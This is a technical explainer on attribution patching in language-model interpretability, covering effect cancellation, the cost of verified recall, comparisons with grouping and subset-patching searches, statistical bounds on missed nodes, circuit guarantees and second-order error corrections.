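cancellation ratio of n = 1 − |Σ I(n)| / Σ |I(n)|

where both sums run over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of +3 and −2, it is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. (Zhang and Wang use the same name for a different quantity, on a scale where 1 means no cancellation.) The team calculated the ratio from true effects on the 120 name-completion pairs, in Pythia models of several sizes, and report that cancellation is frequent. They did not test how many false negatives it would cause if one averaged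 the signed estimates instead.

Their paper defines a node's true effect over many pairs inconsistently. The main text takes the absolute value of the average effect, while an appendix averages the absolute values. The node above would score 0.5 by the first definition and 2.5 by the second. A researcher should choose one definition before verification, because under the first, many nodes with effects of mixed sign will be false positives.

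Averaging over prompt pairs also reduces the need for GradDrop. Cancellation within a prompt hides a node only when the estimation error brings the estimated total close to zero, and that error tends to vary from pair to pair. Suppose the neuron with effects of +10 and −9 has the same true effects on four pairs, but attribution patching estimates the indirect part as −9.9, −8.6, −9.4 and −10.8. The totals are 0.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.8, and their average absolute value is 0.73. The first pair alone would have hidden the neuron, but the average is close enough to the true value of 1 for the screen to find it. GradDrop would need its extra backward passes for all four pairs, so the team recommend it for single prompt pairs and not for larger sets.

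That advice depends on the errors varying between prompts, which they may not always do. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching tends to misestimate the same attention heads in the same direction across prompts of one task, most clearly in factual completion. If the error in a node's indirect part stayed at about 10% on every pair, the estimate would be close to zero each time, and averaging would not reveal the node. Kramár and colleagues tested only two sets of prompts, one for completing names and one for choosing between "a" and "an", so their results don't rule this out.

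## How much computation does screening save, and how does it compare with other searches?

Zhang and colleagues found that screening the neurons of Gemma-2-9B and then patching a few hundred top candidates was 41 to 48 times faster than patching every neuron. This method still found nearly all of the ten largest effects in each layer. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching needed less computation on Pythia models than any of the several gradient-free searches they compared it with.

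### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare searches by what they call the cost of verified recall. This is the computation needed to find all of the K nodes with the largest true effects, including the computation spent on ranking the nodes. If r(k) is the screen rank of the node with the k-th largest true effect, then

cost(K) = estimation cost + max(r(1), …, r(K))

where both terms are in forward passes. The second term is the number of nodes the researcher has to patch, working down the list, before the last of the K turns up.

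Suppose the four nodes with the largest true effects have screen ranks 1, 3, 2 and 40. The table compares the number of verifications needed with the number an oracle would need, where an oracle is an imaginary search that is given the true order in advance.

| Nodes to find (K) | Screen rank of the K-th largest | Nodes patched | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
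| 4 | 40 | 40 | 4 |

Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Including those, finding three nodes takes 7 passes and finding four takes 44. Nearly all of the difference comes from one node that attribution patching ranked much too low, at 40th. That node would add no passes to a search for the top 100, which requires patching at least 100 nodes anyway.

Nobody can calculate this number of forward passes during a real search, because that requires knowing which nodes have the largest effects. It is useful for testing search methods when someone has already patched every node. Patching every node takes a lot of computation, which is the main reason many of the paper's experiments use a single prompt pair. For sets of prompt pairs, the team counts forward passes per pair.

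### Summarising the cost in one number

The cost depends on K, so each method has a curve rather than a single score. To compare methods across many models, Kramár and colleagues reduce the curve to one number, the inverse-rank-weighted relative geometric mean. They divide the cost at each K by the oracle's cost, which is simply K, and take a weighted geometric mean of these ratios with weights of 1/K:

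relative cost = exp( Σ (1/K) · ln(cost(K)/K) / Σ (1/K) )

An oracle scores 1. The weights give similar importance to each order of magnitude of K. If K runs from 1 to 1,000, the first ten values get 39% of the total weight, the next ninety get 30%, and the remaining nine hundred get 31%.

This favours methods that take little computation to get started. GradDrop on a 12-layer model adds the equivalent of 13 forward passes to the four that attribution patching needs. Suppose it moves the fourth node in the example from rank 40 to rank 4 and leaves the others where they were:

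| Nodes to find (K) | Cost with attribution patching | Cost with GradDrop added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 20 |
| 4 | 44 | 21 |
| Relative cost | 4.5 | 11.5 |

GradDrop finds all four nodes with less than half the computation, but its relative cost is more than twice as high. Relative cost is a useful summary for a researcher who wants only a few nodes and would accept missing one. For someone who needs the complete list, the computation required at that value of K is more useful. The team give similar advice and note that AtP\* looks worse on relative cost when there are no additional false negatives for it to find.

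### The models, nodes and prompts

The experiments used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues treated attention nodes and neuron nodes separately because they expected the typical effect of a single node to differ between the two.

| Prompts | Clean prompt | Reference prompt | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pair | Barcelona, completed with "Spain" | Beijing, completed with "China" | Neurons |
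| Name pair | Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to "Jessica" | The same, but Ashley gives the drink to "Michael" | Attention |
| Random pair | A sentence about worries over a festival | An unrelated fragment about rules and regulations | Both |
| 120 name pairs | Two names, completed with the one not repeated | A third name replaces the repeated one | Attention |
| 100 article pairs | An object that takes "a", such as a drum | An object that takes "an", such as an umbrella | Neurons |

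The city and name pairs are probably easy cases, because their prompts differ by about one word and earlier research suggests that each behaviour depends on a fairly small part of the model. The team included the random pair, taken from a large collection of training text, to test two prompts that have nothing in common.

The 120 name pairs come from choosing three of six names in every order (6 × 5 × 4). The 100 article pairs combine ten objects that take "a" with ten that take "an". Small models did poorly on the article task without examples, so each prompt begins with one worked example using "a pear" and one using "an orange". The order of the two examples affected performance, but not in a consistent direction.

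### Searching without gradients

The simplest alternative is to patch nodes in random order. With 10,000 nodes, this takes an average of about 5,000 patches to find the node with the largest effect and about 8,000 to find all of the top four.

A set of prompt pairs allows a better version, which works in rounds. Suppose there are 12,000 nodes and 120 pairs. In each round, the researcher patches every unverified node on one new pair, ranks the nodes by their average effect so far, and fully verifies the top 100. Patching 12,000 nodes once takes about as much computation as patching 100 nodes on all 120 pairs, so the effort is split evenly between exploring and verifying. This finds a node early if its effect is large on many pairs. A node that responds to only one name may take many rounds to find, and Kramár and colleagues saw a few such nodes.

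The other alternatives patch many nodes at once. They rely on effects being roughly additive, meaning that patching a group changes the metric by about the sum of its members' individual effects.

The Blocks method randomly assigns nodes to groups of a fixed size and patches each group as a whole. It then goes through the groups in order of absolute effect, largest first, and patches their members one at a time. Larger groups reduce the number of groups to test but contain more irrelevant nodes to check. The table below shows the maximum number of patches needed for 10,000 nodes if effects are additive and unimportant nodes have no effect. The last column assumes that every important node is in a different group.

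| Group size | One important node | 25 important nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,673 | 1,817 |
| 20 | 520 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 227 | 1,667 |
| 250 | 290 | 6,290 |

The best size depends on how many important nodes there are, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

The Hierarchical method tries to avoid this choice by arranging groups inside larger groups. It patches the largest groups first, splits the one with the biggest effect into B parts, patches those, and continues until it reaches single nodes. Kramár and colleagues chose B = 3 with a simple calculation. If only one node has any effect, the search has to go through log_B N levels to isolate it among N nodes, with B patches at each level:

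patches = B · log_B N = (B / ln B) · ln N

B / ln B is smallest when B is e, about 2.72, and 3 is the best whole number. For 10,000 nodes, the formula gives about 25 patches with B = 3, compared with 27 for B = 2 or 4 and 40 for B = 10. The patch counts for 2, 3 and 4 are close, so this choice probably made little difference to the results.

The number of levels matters more because it sets the size of the largest groups. The team tried between 2 and 12 levels. With 2 levels, the largest groups have 9 nodes, and with 12 they have up to 531,441. A real model has many nodes with small effects, and in a group of that size their combined effect can easily hide the effect of the one node that matters.

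Both grouping methods can miss important nodes whose effects cancel within a group. If one node has an effect of +3 and another in the same group has −3, the group's total effect is about zero and the search leaves that group until last. Attribution patching avoids this problem because it estimates each node's effect separately, although opposing effects of a single node can still make its estimate misleading.

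A group can also look important when none of its members is. If either of two nodes is enough to produce a behaviour, patching both breaks it but patching one changes nothing. A group containing both therefore has a large effect, so the search goes on to test its members, even though each of the two nodes has a true effect of zero.

The Blocks and Hierarchical searches must repeat their patches for every prompt pair, so a search over 120 pairs takes 120 times as many forward passes as a search over one. Subset patching draws new random groups of components for each run and estimates each component's effect from the averages. It can use a different prompt pair for each run, so it handles large sets of prompts better.

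### How the searches compared

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching needed less computation in every setting than the methods without gradients, which did better than uninformed patching. AtP\* improved on plain attribution patching when the aim was to find every important node on a single prompt pair.

If anything, the comparison favored the grouping methods and subset patching, which have settings to tune, such as group size, while attribution patching has none. The team tried several values with five random seeds each, then reported whichever value needed the least computation. A researcher who didn't know the true effects couldn't choose settings this way.

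A single missed node can greatly increase the computation needed to find all of the top K nodes, so the team also measured how much is needed to find 90% of them. If nine of the ten largest nodes rank in the first 12 and the tenth ranks 900th, finding all ten takes 900 patches, but finding nine takes only 12. The results with this looser target for Pythia-12B on the city and name pairs showed that AtP\* had missed only a small minority of the nodes, so most of the extra computation for complete recall goes to finding those few.

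Attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on the random pair of prompts. The team treat this as tentative evidence that the screen doesn't need two carefully matched prompts or a behaviour confined to a few parts of the model. But the evidence comes from a single pair, chosen partly because the smallest model already predicted both texts well.

Attribution patching also did well on the 120 name pairs and the 100 article pairs, although GradDrop helped less there.

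All of these comparisons of computation used noising. AtP\* ranked nodes less accurately under denoising, so finding the same nodes would take more patches and screening might save less.

### Which method to choose

The recommendations in Kramár and colleagues depend on what the researcher is patching and on how many prompt pairs:

| Nodes | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
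| Neurons | AtP\* | Attribution patching |
| Whole layers or runs of adjacent layers | Activation patching, or Blocks if that is too slow | Activation patching, or subset patching if that is too slow |

Whether AtP\* is worth using on a single pair depends on how many nodes the researcher plans to verify. GradDrop adds the equivalent of about one forward pass per layer, or 41 in a 40-layer model. For someone who plans to patch 1,000 nodes, this is 4% of the computation, and moving a single important node up the ranking by more than 41 places could save more forward passes than GradDrop adds. Someone who wants to patch only the top five nodes would go from 9 forward passes to 50.

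They suggest Blocks for a single pair partly because its results are easy to interpret. Either alternative is rarely necessary for whole layers, but patching every layer at every position of a long prompt can require too many patches.

Evidence from robot-control models supports using activation patching for whole layers. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, attribution patching failed on *π*0.5 but closely tracked activation patching in a second model, GR00T N1.7. Testing the approximation only on GR00T N1.7 would have given no reason to expect the failure. The approximation also saved little computation. The part of GR00T N1.7 that generates actions has 32 layers, so patching each of them takes 32 forward passes per example, only about eight times as much computation as the gradient estimate. The study used denoising, so component size may not be the only reason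 for the poor result on *π*0.5.

Kramár and colleagues think their advice is best supported for the kinds of nodes, focused prompts and metric they tested. For anything else, they recommend checking before relying on it.

### Evidence from newer models

The main weakness of these experiments is that they cover only one model family and five sets of prompts, three of which contain a single pair. Two papers from 2026 test attribution patching on other model families. Neither measures the full curve of computation against verified recall, but each reports results close to a single point on it.

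Zhang and Wang compared rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 on a name-completion task for which earlier work had identified the important heads. Attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects in its top 20. The missing head, seventh by true effect, ranked 27th because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Patching the first 27 heads would therefore have found all 20. Including four forward passes for the screen, this takes 31 forward passes per prompt pair, compared with 20 if the top heads were known in advance and 144 for patching every head.

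The full rankings agreed much less well. Zhang and Wang measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, a value of 0.35 means the screen puts two randomly chosen heads in the right order about 68% of the time.

Verification can take little computation even when τ is low. Most heads have little effect on any one behaviour, and misordering them lowers τ without moving an important head down the list, so it doesn't add to the computation needed for verified recall. A high τ doesn't guarantee a short search either, because one important head near the bottom of the list would hardly lower τ.

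Zhang and colleagues measured the saving more directly. They patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three Gemma-2-9B layers and compared the time this took with the time needed for screening and verification.

| Task | Screen alone | Screen and verification | Every neuron | Speed-up from screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 0.29 s | 2.61 s | 125.24 s | 48 times |
| Completing a fact | 0.28 s | 1.29 s | 53.43 s | 41 times |
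| Subject-verb agreement | 0.29 s | 1.67 s | 69.23 s | 41 times |

All times are per layer. The speed-up in the last column compares full patching with the screen and verification combined. Verification takes most of that combined time, so a faster screen would help very little. Searching the whole model at once could save more, because one backward pass ranks the neurons in every layer. But the screen would then have to pick out the important neurons from many more candidates, and finding the top ten in each layer separately doesn't test whether it can.

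The same paper reports a similar result for attention heads. In one test on the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, patching the heads with the largest estimates found an average of 99.2% of the ten largest effects.

Screening saves much less computation when a researcher needs accurate values for all the neurons instead of a list of the neurons with the largest values. On the fact-completion task, Zhang and colleagues had to patch 5,664 of the 14,336 neurons in each Gemma-2-9B layer before the total error fell to 1% of the total effect.

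## How can one bound what the screen missed?

A researcher can use random sampling to bound what the screen missed without patching every remaining node. Patching random subsets of the remaining nodes together gives an upper bound on the largest effect among those nodes. To get an upper bound on how many have an effect above a chosen size, the researcher can instead patch a random sample of them one at a time.

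Kramár and colleagues propose running the subset method alongside AtP\* as a diagnostic, but only when a false negative would matter.

### Subset patching

Each run of subset patching picks a prompt pair at random and includes each node in the subset with probability p, independently of the others. It then patches the whole subset in one forward pass and records the change in the metric. After many runs, the estimated effect of node n is

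estimate(n) = mean effect of subsets with n − mean effect of subsets without n

Other nodes appear equally often in both groups, so their contributions cancel on average. Every run adds information about every node, so 10,000 forward passes can be enough to learn something about 100,000 nodes.

The effects of different nodes don't simply add up in a real model, however. Kramár and colleagues work out the resulting bias for a model in which nodes interact in pairs. Write I(m) for the true effect of node m and σ_nm for the extra change in the metric when n and m are patched together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The expected effects of the two groups of subsets are

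with n: I(n) + p · Σ_m I(m) + p · Σ_m σ_nm + pairs not involving n

without n: p · Σ_m I(m) + pairs not involving n

where the sums run over all nodes other than n. The pairs that don't involve n contribute the same amount to both, so subtracting leaves

expected estimate = I(n) + p · Σ_m σ_nm

The bias is p times the node's summed interactions. A small p helps, but the sum can be large in a model with many nodes. Suppose a node has a true effect of 0.10 and an interaction of −0.00005 with each of 100,000 others. Its interactions add up to −5, so the expected estimate is 0.05 with p = 0.01 and −0.05 with p = 0.03. More runs would reduce the noise in these estimates but not the bias.

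The team tried these two values of p after noticing early on that larger values consistently did worse. They left smaller values to future work.

### The noise in the estimates

Subset patching gives noisy estimates of a single node's effect because each subset contains many other nodes. With 100,000 nodes and p = 0.01, a run patches about 1,000 at once, so the effect of any one of them is hard to distinguish from the total.

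If effects add up exactly and there is only one prompt pair, the noise is easy to calculate. A node with effect I(m) contributes p(1 − p) · I(m)² to the variance of the subset effects. In M runs, node n appears in about pM subsets and is missing from (1 − p)M. Combining these gives a standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, of

standard error ≈ √( Σ I(m)² / M )

The probability p has dropped out, so under these assumptions lowering it doesn't make the estimates noisier. Lowering it also reduces the bias from interactions. But p can't be arbitrarily low, because a node that appears in only a handful of subsets has too few observations for the statistical test described below.

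The formula also shows why it helps to set aside the nodes ranked highest by the screen before sampling. If the squared effects of the remaining nodes sum to 1, leaving in one node with an effect of 2 would raise the sum to 5 and more than double the standard error for every other node. Kramár and colleagues describe the diagnostic as patching random subsets of the remaining nodes, although their printed algorithm samples from all nodes.

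### From estimates to a bound

The diagnostic sets aside the K nodes that AtP\* ranks highest. For each remaining node, it tests the null hypothesis that the node's absolute effect is at least some threshold θ. The null hypothesis is a large effect, rather than no effect as in an ordinary significance test, because the researcher wants to rule out large effects.

The test is Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups that may differ in size and spread. Its statistic is

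t = (θ − |estimate|) / standard error

A large t means the estimate is far below θ. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this large if the true effect were exactly θ. (This p-value is unrelated to p, the probability of including a node.) The researcher takes the largest p-value among the remaining nodes, then finds the smallest θ at which it is still below the target, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

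This last step is a search for the lowest such θ, as the paper's main text correctly has it. An appendix has "largest" instead, which must be a slip. If the data rule out effects of 0.06 or more, they also rule out effects of 0.6 or more, so there is no largest θ.

The search isn't strictly necessary, because one can solve for the threshold of each node directly:

upper limit(n) = |estimate| + critical value × standard error

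For a node that appears in 100 subsets, the critical value for 95% confidence is about 1.66. The bound for the whole remainder is the highest upper limit of any node in it.

The calculation needs only the count, sum and sum of squares of the subset effects with and without each node. An implementation should use the usual formula for the standard deviation, because the printed one subtracts the squared mean once instead of once per observation. This makes the standard deviation too large whenever the mean isn't zero. The error is conservative, but with a mean of 0.5 and a true standard deviation of 0.10, it would make the standard error about five times too large.

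### Why the largest p-value needs no correction

Running 100,000 tests at the 5% level would normally produce thousands of false alarms, so a researcher would have to use a much stricter level. The diagnostic needs no such correction because it yields its conclusion only when every test rejects.

Suppose the claim is false, so that at least one remaining node has an effect of θ or more. To make the claim, the researcher must wrongly reject the hypothesis for that node, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the tests for the other nodes to reject as well cannot raise this probability, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%.

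Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with tests that reject when any single result is significant, which need a correction for multiple testing. The same logic applies to drug trials in which a treatment has to succeed on several outcomes at once. Each outcome is then tested at the ordinary significance level without adjustment, as *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* explains.

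Having many nodes still loosens the bound, because the node with the highest upper limit is often one whose effect was overestimated by chance. Among 100,000 nodes with no effect, about one will have an estimate more than 4.4 standard errors from zero. Adding the critical value of 1.66 gives a bound of about six standard errors, even though the largest true effect is zero.

### A worked example

With 10,000 runs on one prompt pair and p = 0.01, each of 100,000 remaining nodes appears in about 100 subsets and is missing from about 9,900. If the standard deviation of the subset effects is 0.10, the standard error is √(0.10²/100 + 0.10²/9,900), or 0.01005.

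Here are three of the nodes, with the p-values for two thresholds:

| Node | Estimate | p-value at θ = 0.05 | p-value at θ = 0.061 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.029 |
| B | −0.031 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| C | 0.044 | 0.28 | 0.047 | 0.061 |

If C has the highest upper limit of all 100,000 nodes, the researcher can claim with 95% confidence that no remaining node has an absolute effect of 0.061 or more. The researcher cannot make the same claim for θ = 0.05. C is the only node in the table with an upper limit above 0.05, but about 90 of 100,000 nodes with no effect would also have one by chance. C may well have no effect, because its estimate is 4.4 standard errors from zero, which is about the largest deviation one would expect among 100,000 such nodes.

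The researcher could measure C's true effect in one forward pass by patching it alone. But they couldn't then remove C from the table and report the next-highest limit as the new bound, because the argument for skipping the correction holds only if the set of nodes was fixed before anyone looked at the subset results. If 1,000 nodes had true effects of 0.05, about 50 of them would have upper limits below 0.05 by chance. Someone who verified nodes from the highest limit down would eventually be left with mostly those 50 and a bound that was too low. To bound the smaller set, the researcher needs new runs.

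The bound shrinks slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Reducing the bound from 0.061 to about 0.03 would take 40,000 runs. A bound of 0.02 would take more than 90,000, and 100,000 runs would be enough to patch every node individually and measure its effect exactly. On a single prompt pair, the diagnostic is worthwhile only if the researcher can accept a bound several times larger than the typical effect of the remaining nodes.

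### The test on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 nodes as ranked by AtP\* and calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence as the number of runs grew. They already knew the true effects, so they could compare the bounds with the largest true effect among the remaining nodes.

In the highlighted example with a single prompt pair, AtP\* had missed a node with a fairly large effect, and the runs used to compute the bound revealed it reasonably early. In the example with many prompt pairs, AtP\* missed no node with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as runs accumulated.

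Raising the confidence level increases the bound relatively little. In the invented example above, the bound for node C would be 0.057 at 90% confidence, 0.068 at 99% and 0.076 at 99.9%. Most of it comes from C's estimate, which doesn't depend on the confidence level.

The team also plots bounds for the other prompts they studied, all on Pythia-12B. These curves are encouraging, but a few examples can't show whether a 99% bound fails only 1% of the time. Testing this would take many runs of the whole diagnostic on models with known effects.

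The diagnostic takes much less compute relative to verification when there are many prompt pairs. Verifying 1,024 nodes on each of 120 pairs takes 122,880 forward passes. Subset patching draws a new pair for each run, so 10,000 runs take 10,000 passes, or about 83 per pair. On a single pair, the same 10,000 runs would take almost ten times as many passes as verifying the 1,024 nodes. The real saving is a little smaller because differences between prompts add noise to the subset effects.

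### When the bound can fail

The bound depends on the effects being roughly additive. In the earlier example, interactions cut the expected estimate of a node's effect from 0.10 to 0.05. With a standard error of 0.01, the upper limit would usually be around 0.067, well below the true effect. Such a failure is plausible when patching a large subset has already destroyed the behaviour, so patching one more node makes little difference. In a model with 2.7 billion neuron nodes, even p = 0.01 means patching 27 million of them at a time.

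The bias formula suggests a way to check for this. If interactions come only in pairs, the bias is three times as large at p = 0.03 as at p = 0.01. A researcher can run both and compare the estimates. When they differ by more than the noise, the combination

(3 × estimate at 0.01 − estimate at 0.03) / 2

removes the bias, though it is noisier than either estimate. For the node above, this gives (0.15 + 0.05)/2, which is the correct 0.10. Interactions among three or more nodes would leave some bias behind.

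Welch's test also assumes that the subset effects are approximately normal, without much skew. Kramár and colleagues report that this tended to hold when they inspected the data. One would expect it to hold on a single prompt pair if each subset effect is the sum of many small contributions. They suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, may be more reliable but would take more computation.

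Skew is a more serious problem over many prompt pairs. Suppose a node has an effect of 6 on two of 120 pairs and none on the rest, so its average effect is 0.10. If the node appears in 100 subsets, there is a 19% chance that none of them uses either pair. The data would then show no sign of the effect, and a bound of 0.061 would be wrong much more often than the intended 5% of the time.

Over many prompt pairs, the diagnostic also bounds only the signed average effect, so the bound can be very low even for a set containing a node whose effects cancel across pairs. Subset patching can't average absolute values as the screen does, because it never measures a single node's effect on its own.

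### Bounding the number of missed nodes

The researcher can't tell from a bound of 0.061 how many effects are just below it. The remainder could contain one node with an effect of 0.05 or hundreds of such nodes.

To bound the number, the researcher can choose a threshold for what counts as important, draw a random sample of the remaining nodes and patch each one individually. If a fraction q of the remaining nodes are above the threshold, the probability that a sample of n contains none of them is about (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that makes this probability 0.05:

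n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so q ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as a way to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced, provided the trial had more than 30 patients. The guide warns that finding no cases doesn't mean a treatment never causes the side effect.

Suppose the researcher patches 300 of 100,000 remaining nodes and finds none above the threshold. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the share of important nodes is 3/300, or 1%, so the screen could have missed up to about 1,000 of them. An exact calculation, which accounts for never drawing the same node twice, gives 992. If one of the 300 nodes were above the threshold, the limit would rise to about 1,570 nodes.

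The limit is an upper bound on how many nodes the screen missed, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that using the rule to assign a frequency to an unobserved side effect can make it look more common than it is.

Even so, 1% of a large remainder can be far more nodes than the verified list contains. If verification found 50 important nodes and 992 are still missing, the search has found less than 5% of the important nodes. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, make this point about a similar problem in medical research, where software ranks thousands of papers by predicted relevance and reviewers read from the top. They argue that reviewers should set a target for the share of relevant papers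 to find, then sample the unread papers at random until they can reject the hypothesis that they have missed the target.

When their test is applied to nodes, a strong claim requires a large sample. To show that the 50 verified nodes are at least 80% of all the important ones, a researcher must rule out that 13 or more are missing. The probability that a sample of n nodes misses all 13 is about (1 − n/100,000)¹³, which falls to 0.05 when n is about 20,600. Ruling out even a single missing node with 95% confidence would take a sample of 95,000, which is almost the full sweep.

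Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also criticise the common practice of stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row. The equivalent here is to stop verification after, say, 300 consecutive nodes with small effects. Those nodes are adjacent in the ranking, so they aren't a random sample of what's left. If important nodes are at least as common among them as further down, the rule of three gives a conservative limit. But attention saturation produces estimates close to zero for important queries and keys, which could put many of them near the bottom of the ranking.

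### Choosing between the two checks

| | Random subsets | Random sample of single nodes |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | Largest remaining effect | Number of remaining nodes above a threshold |
| What it assumes | Roughly additive effects, little skew | Only that the sample is random |
| Passes in the examples, one prompt pair | 10,000 | 300 |
| Passes in the examples, 120 prompt pairs | 10,000, with more noise | 36,000 |

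The subset method is much better at finding a single large effect. A sample of 300 nodes has a 0.3% chance of including one particular node out of 100,000. In the worked example, a node with an effect of 1 would stand out clearly after about 1,000 runs of subset patching, even though only about ten of the subsets would include it.

Sampling single nodes is better at revealing many moderate effects. If 2,000 of the remaining nodes had effects of 0.02 in either direction, the subset bound of 0.061 would be correct but would not show that these nodes exist. A sample of 300 nodes would contain about six of them, with about a 0.2% chance of containing none.

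The subset runs can also be used to bound how many nodes have large effects. If effects on a single pair are additive, the variance of the subset effects divided by p(1 − p) equals the sum of the squared node effects. This sum is 1.01 in the worked example, so at most 1.01/0.05², or about 400 nodes, could have effects of 0.05 or more. This bound needs no extra forward passes, but unlike the one from a random sample, it relies on additivity.

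Both checks count only nodes that activation patching would show to be important, so both will miss a redundant component whose removal changes nothing while its backup still works.

### What guarantees for circuits cover

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Two methods from 2026 provide formal guarantees for circuits, but neither bounds the size or number of the components a search missed.

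Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit won't change if someone makes small edits to the examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, run an existing search method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is certified as in the circuit if the search includes it in nearly all the repeats, and certified as out if the search nearly always leaves it out. In between, the method abstains and drops the component. With a required agreement τ and a deletion probability d, the decisions hold for up to

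r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log d ⌋

added, removed or replaced examples. For τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the examples each time gives r = 1, and deleting 90% gives r = 5.

A certified exclusion therefore means that the search consistently leaves the component out, not that the component has a small effect. If attention saturation makes attribution patching underestimate a query's effect on every prompt, a search based on those estimates will wrongly exclude the query every time, and the method will certify the exclusion.

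On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones and still reached full accuracy. This suggests that the ordinary circuits contained many connections the tasks didn't need, but it isn't evidence about false negatives, because certification can only remove components that the underlying search would have kept.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) comes closer to bounding what lies outside a circuit. One of its proven guarantees, patching robustness, limits how far the model's output can move when the components outside the circuit are patched. The output moves by no more than a chosen tolerance for every combination of values those components can take as the input varies over a continuous region.

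This guarantee bounds only the joint effect of everything outside the circuit. As in the Blocks and Hierarchical searches, large opposing effects within that group could cancel, and the circuit would still pass. Hadad and colleagues also prove several kinds of minimality. One kind means that removing any single component from the circuit would break the guarantee. This rules out unnecessary components inside the circuit, but not important ones outside it.

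Their proofs rely on software that mathematically verifies properties of neural networks, and they tested the method on standard vision models from neural network verification research. Anani and colleagues note that relying on exact verifiers restricts the method to small models and datasets. The number of verification queries is also a problem, because guaranteeing that no single component can be removed may take a number proportional to the square of the number of components. For 100,000 nodes, that would be on the order of 10 billion queries.

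## How large are the remaining errors, and do better estimates remove them?

The QK fix and GradDrop each target one known cause of missed nodes, but neither measures how wrong a particular estimate is. Zhang and Wang estimate that error using the second derivatives that attribution patching leaves out. Adding their correction reduced the error on the most important attention heads by about 80% in some tests. But on factual completion, errors of 32% to 64% remained, and calculating the correction separately for each head takes more computation than patching the head.

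### The second-order term

Write δ for the change a′ − a that a patch makes, and imagine making the change gradually, with φ(t) = f(a + tδ) as t goes from 0 to 1. The true effect is φ(1) − φ(0) and the estimate is the starting slope, φ′(0), so Taylor's theorem gives

estimation error = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · φ″(t) dt

Here φ″(t) is the curvature of the metric along the path, which equals δᵀHδ with the second derivatives H taken at that point. If the curvature stays the same all the way, the integral is half its starting value. Otherwise there is also a remainder:

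estimation error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

If H changes by at most L per unit of distance, the curvature at t differs from its starting value by at most L · t · ‖δ‖³, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so

|remainder| ≤ L‖δ‖³ / 6

Halving the size of the patch therefore divides the first term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

The correction adds the first term to the estimate. Calculating all of H would be expensive, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP):

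1. Run the ordinary backward pass to get the gradient g, keeping a record of the calculation so that the software can differentiate it again.
2. Run a second backward pass starting from the number g · δ, which gives Hδ.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the estimate.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

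reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated effect|

When the remainder is small, the score is roughly the size of the error relative to the estimate. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably good. A score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it.

For example, if M(a) = a², with a = 1 on the clean prompt and a step of 1, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. The corrected estimate is 3, which is exact because a quadratic has no terms beyond the second order. The score is 1/2 = 0.5, which equals the error of 1 divided by the estimate of 2.

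L is unknown in a real model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at three points along each path. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound is not guaranteed to hold, because three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest.

### Correcting a saturated softmax

The correction helps much less in the sigmoid example from the discussion of the QK fix, where a patch lowers an attention logit from 6 to −2. At 6, the slope is 0.0025 and the second derivative is about −0.0025, so the correction is ½ × (−0.0025) × 8² = −0.079, about four times the original estimate of −0.020. A score of 4 is a clear warning, but the corrected estimate of −0.098 is still only 11% of the true change, because the curve is so flat at the starting point that its second derivative is also tiny.

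The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, calculates a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and adds up the results. Each step's remainder is at most L‖δ/K‖³/6, so the total is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling the number of steps should reduce the remaining error to about a quarter once the steps are small enough.

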